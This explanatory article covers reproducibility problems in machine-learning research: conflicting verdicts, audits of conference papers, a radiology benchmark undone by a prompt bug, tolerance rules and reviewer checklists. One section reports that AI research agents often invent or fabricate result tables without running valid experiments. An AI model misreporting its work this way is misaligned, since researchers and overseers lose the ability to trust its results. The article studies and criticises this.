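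One such conflict shows how two teams can both report their results correctly. An unnamed commenter described it in a reply to ProCreations, a participant who placed second. A mathematical statement was supposed to hold for values up to and including 2/3. One team tested 2/3 and found that the statement failed there. Another tested smaller values, including one just below 2/3, attributed the poor result near 2/3 to slow convergence, and reported success. The judge accepted both logbooks because each verdict was based on the evidence in its logbook. A verdict of "verified" therefore describes one team's test, and readers need to check which cases that test covered.

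According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers told the judge to treat each logbook's own conclusion as unreliable, and they re-verified every claimed falsification. Some were wrong. Dong and colleagues mention one that the organisers withdrew because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Others held up, including one based on a flawed theorem about robustness and one based on a program whose training objective differed from the one in the paper's theory. Several authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. The 23% therefore includes both correct and mistaken falsifications, and nobody has published how many there are of each.

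The company SAI tried to reproduce a smaller and more select group, the 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks. Its AI system reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in 8. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the 8 as a share of 105 completed reproductions. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程浅, 2026) reports them as a share of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, and describes the 58 papers in which 40% or fewer of the claims were reproduced as impossible to reproduce. That label is too strong, for the same reasons as in *RECLAIM*, although four papers relied on models that are no longer available online.

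机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of these papers at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. *RECLAIM* spent $66 per confirmed success, largely because it repeated only one cheap experiment per paper, which a reviewer can afford, while a full reproduction repeats them all.

### A benchmark that fell apart in its own files

Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, shows how many errors can arise between a sound plan and a tidy results table. The benchmark compared chest X-ray reports written by five families of AI models using two prompts, A and B. The audit used files preserved in July 2026 and did not rerun any models.

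The worst problem was that all 60 Claude requests labelled A or B used the same third prompt. The program that sent the requests copied a default prompt when it started, and a later step changed the original but not the copy. File names and table columns were still labelled A and B, but any difference between the two columns was ordinary variation between runs.

Four X-rays used a format where low values mean white. The program did not convert them, so the models received them with black and white reversed. The 30 X-ray studies came from 28 patients, not 30. Three of the 300 planned reports had no text, and two of the empty files had the status "ok".

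Those gaps then caused errors in the statistics, because the analysis deleted missing cases separately from each column and matched the remaining values by position. If one column lacked case 2, the program compared its value for case 3 with the other columns' values for case 2, and every later row could be mismatched as well. Matching by case number changed the main test statistic from 154.73 to 182.29.

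Kozłowski could repair that calculation, and the corrected table is numerically reproducible. But the comparison of prompts never took place, and recalculation cannot supply it, so the paper withdraws the ranking of models and the claims about prompts. Rerunning the original analysis would not have exposed the prompt error, because the analysis began after the requests were sent. The public archive would not have been enough either, because it lacked the code that connected to the model providers and still held outdated tables.

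SAI's audit found similar but simpler mismatches. As 程浅 reports, one paper's selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but in the released model the figure was 6.31%. Another paper included a table of reliability scores from a judging model that appeared nowhere in its code.

### Papers written by automated research systems

Result tables match their experiments less closely in some papers written by AI systems. These systems take an idea through coding, testing and writing, and they sometimes fill in the table without running a valid experiment. *MLR-Bench* (Chen et al., 2025) reported that coding agents produced invented or invalid results in about 80% of the cases examined.

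Two newer counts also found frequent problems, though they measure different things. *MLReplicate* (2026), which Salunkhe and colleagues summarise, collected 45 manuscripts from six systems. An automated review accepted ten, and human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten. *MLReplicate* did not check the experiments, so the reviewers could have missed unsupported results that looked plausible. On 3 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reported on a study of 135 AI-generated papers. The researchers found integrity defects in 114 of them (84%), and only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review.

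Reading such a manuscript more carefully is a poor defence, particularly if another AI does the reading. In one earlier study, the share of AI-written papers judged comparable with human work ranged from 14% to 82% depending on which model judged them. Checking the code alone is not much better. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that obtained a number and an agent that only wrote plausible code can leave the same files behind. The survey found that 83% of automated research systems released code, but only 38% released the seeds and execution records that would distinguish these cases.

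### How close a rerun must come

For a reproduced result, ACM asks that the rerun agree with the original within a tolerance suited to that kind of experiment, and that any differences should not change the main claims. A rerun can meet one of these conditions without the other.

For the number itself, a workable rule is to accept a difference of up to

t × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation between runs, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original and new runs, and t is the critical value from Student's t (about 2 when there are many runs). The five invented timings of the filter averaged 2.3 ms with a standard deviation of 0.26 ms. If a checker makes five new runs on the same machine and they vary about as much, t is 2.31 and the tolerance is ±0.39 ms. With a single new run, t is 2.78 and the tolerance grows to ±0.80 ms, more than the whole 0.6 ms lead over the earlier system.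 One rerun could therefore match the paper and reveal nothing about which system is faster.

Row D shows why the claim of "surpassing" a rival needs a check separate from the score. If, as before, the filter has an even chance of getting each of 16 of the 500 cases right, its score has a standard deviation of 0.4 points between runs, and two single runs can differ by 1.1 points. A rerun that scores 96.5% is therefore consistent with the published 97.4%, but it is below the rival's 96.8%, so it doesn't support "surpassing".

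The formula needs a few conditions:

- The checker should fix the tolerance before the rerun. Authors can propose one, as at STAI-X, but they have a reason to be generous.
- If the paper gives no spread, the checker has to estimate s from several runs of their own.
- For the same test cases, s should include only variation between runs. Adding the error from the choice of questions would make the tolerance too wide.
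- On a different machine, the checker should time both systems and compare the ratio.
- If the filter gives the same answer every time, the rerun has to match exactly, case by case.

### One hour or one day

A reviewer with one hour should not try to run the experiment. Installing the software could use up the whole hour. Inspecting the files behind one number is a better use of it:

1. Pick the number that the abstract depends on, and find the command, settings and saved output that produced it (10 minutes). If they are missing, that is the first question for the authors.
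2. Recalculate the number from the individual answers, matching them by case number and counting empty or missing ones (20 minutes).
3. Compare the prompts, model names and settings in the logs with those in the paper, and confirm that conditions meant to differ really do (15 minutes).
4. Search the training data for a sample of test cases, and read a few raw answers (15 minutes).

This depends on authors releasing logs, which few conferences require. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) proposes that authors submit logs with the paper for every experiment behind a main claim. Common tools already record them, and logs raise fewer privacy or licensing problems than code does. A dishonest author could forge a log, but that takes more effort than typing a number into a table. Logs would also reveal honest mistakes like the ones in the radiology benchmark.

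In one day, a reviewer can do the hour's inspection and then one small reproduction. *RECLAIM* offers a good model for choosing the target, since it picks the cheapest experiment that still supports the main claim. The reviewer writes down the target, the tolerance and a spending limit, then starts with the authors' main script. In *RECLAIM*, 58 of the 73 successful attempts ran that script, compared with 160 of the 299 failed ones. If a part needs rewriting, it helps to check that part against a number in the paper before going further.

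For the invented filter, the reviewer would spend the day timing both systems on one machine and running both on row D's 500 cases. Any time left is better spent repeating that comparison than starting another. The reviewer should retrain the model that day only if it is small. If the result falls outside the tolerance, the reviewer should check the units, the version and the settings, and send the authors the log before calling the result wrong.

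### Where to publish a failed reproduction

Researchers have had few venues for such work. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 and for years ran mainly as a satellite of larger conferences. It became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. The NeurIPS call for papers invites rigorous confirmations as well as failures, along with studies that use AI tools to replicate papers. MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, which their authors will present in Sydney on 10 December, while NeurIPS accepts thousands of papers each year.

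*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a conference track for papers that show earlier work to be wrong or misleading. One of its examples is *Privacy for Free*, which won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022 and was later publicly contested by other researchers. The proposal argues that flawed papers that win prizes are especially harmful because others build on them and copy their standards. Such a track would need the same safeguard as the ICML challenge, a second check of every refutation, because a reviewer's own mistake, such as confusing seconds with milliseconds, can make a correct result look wrong.
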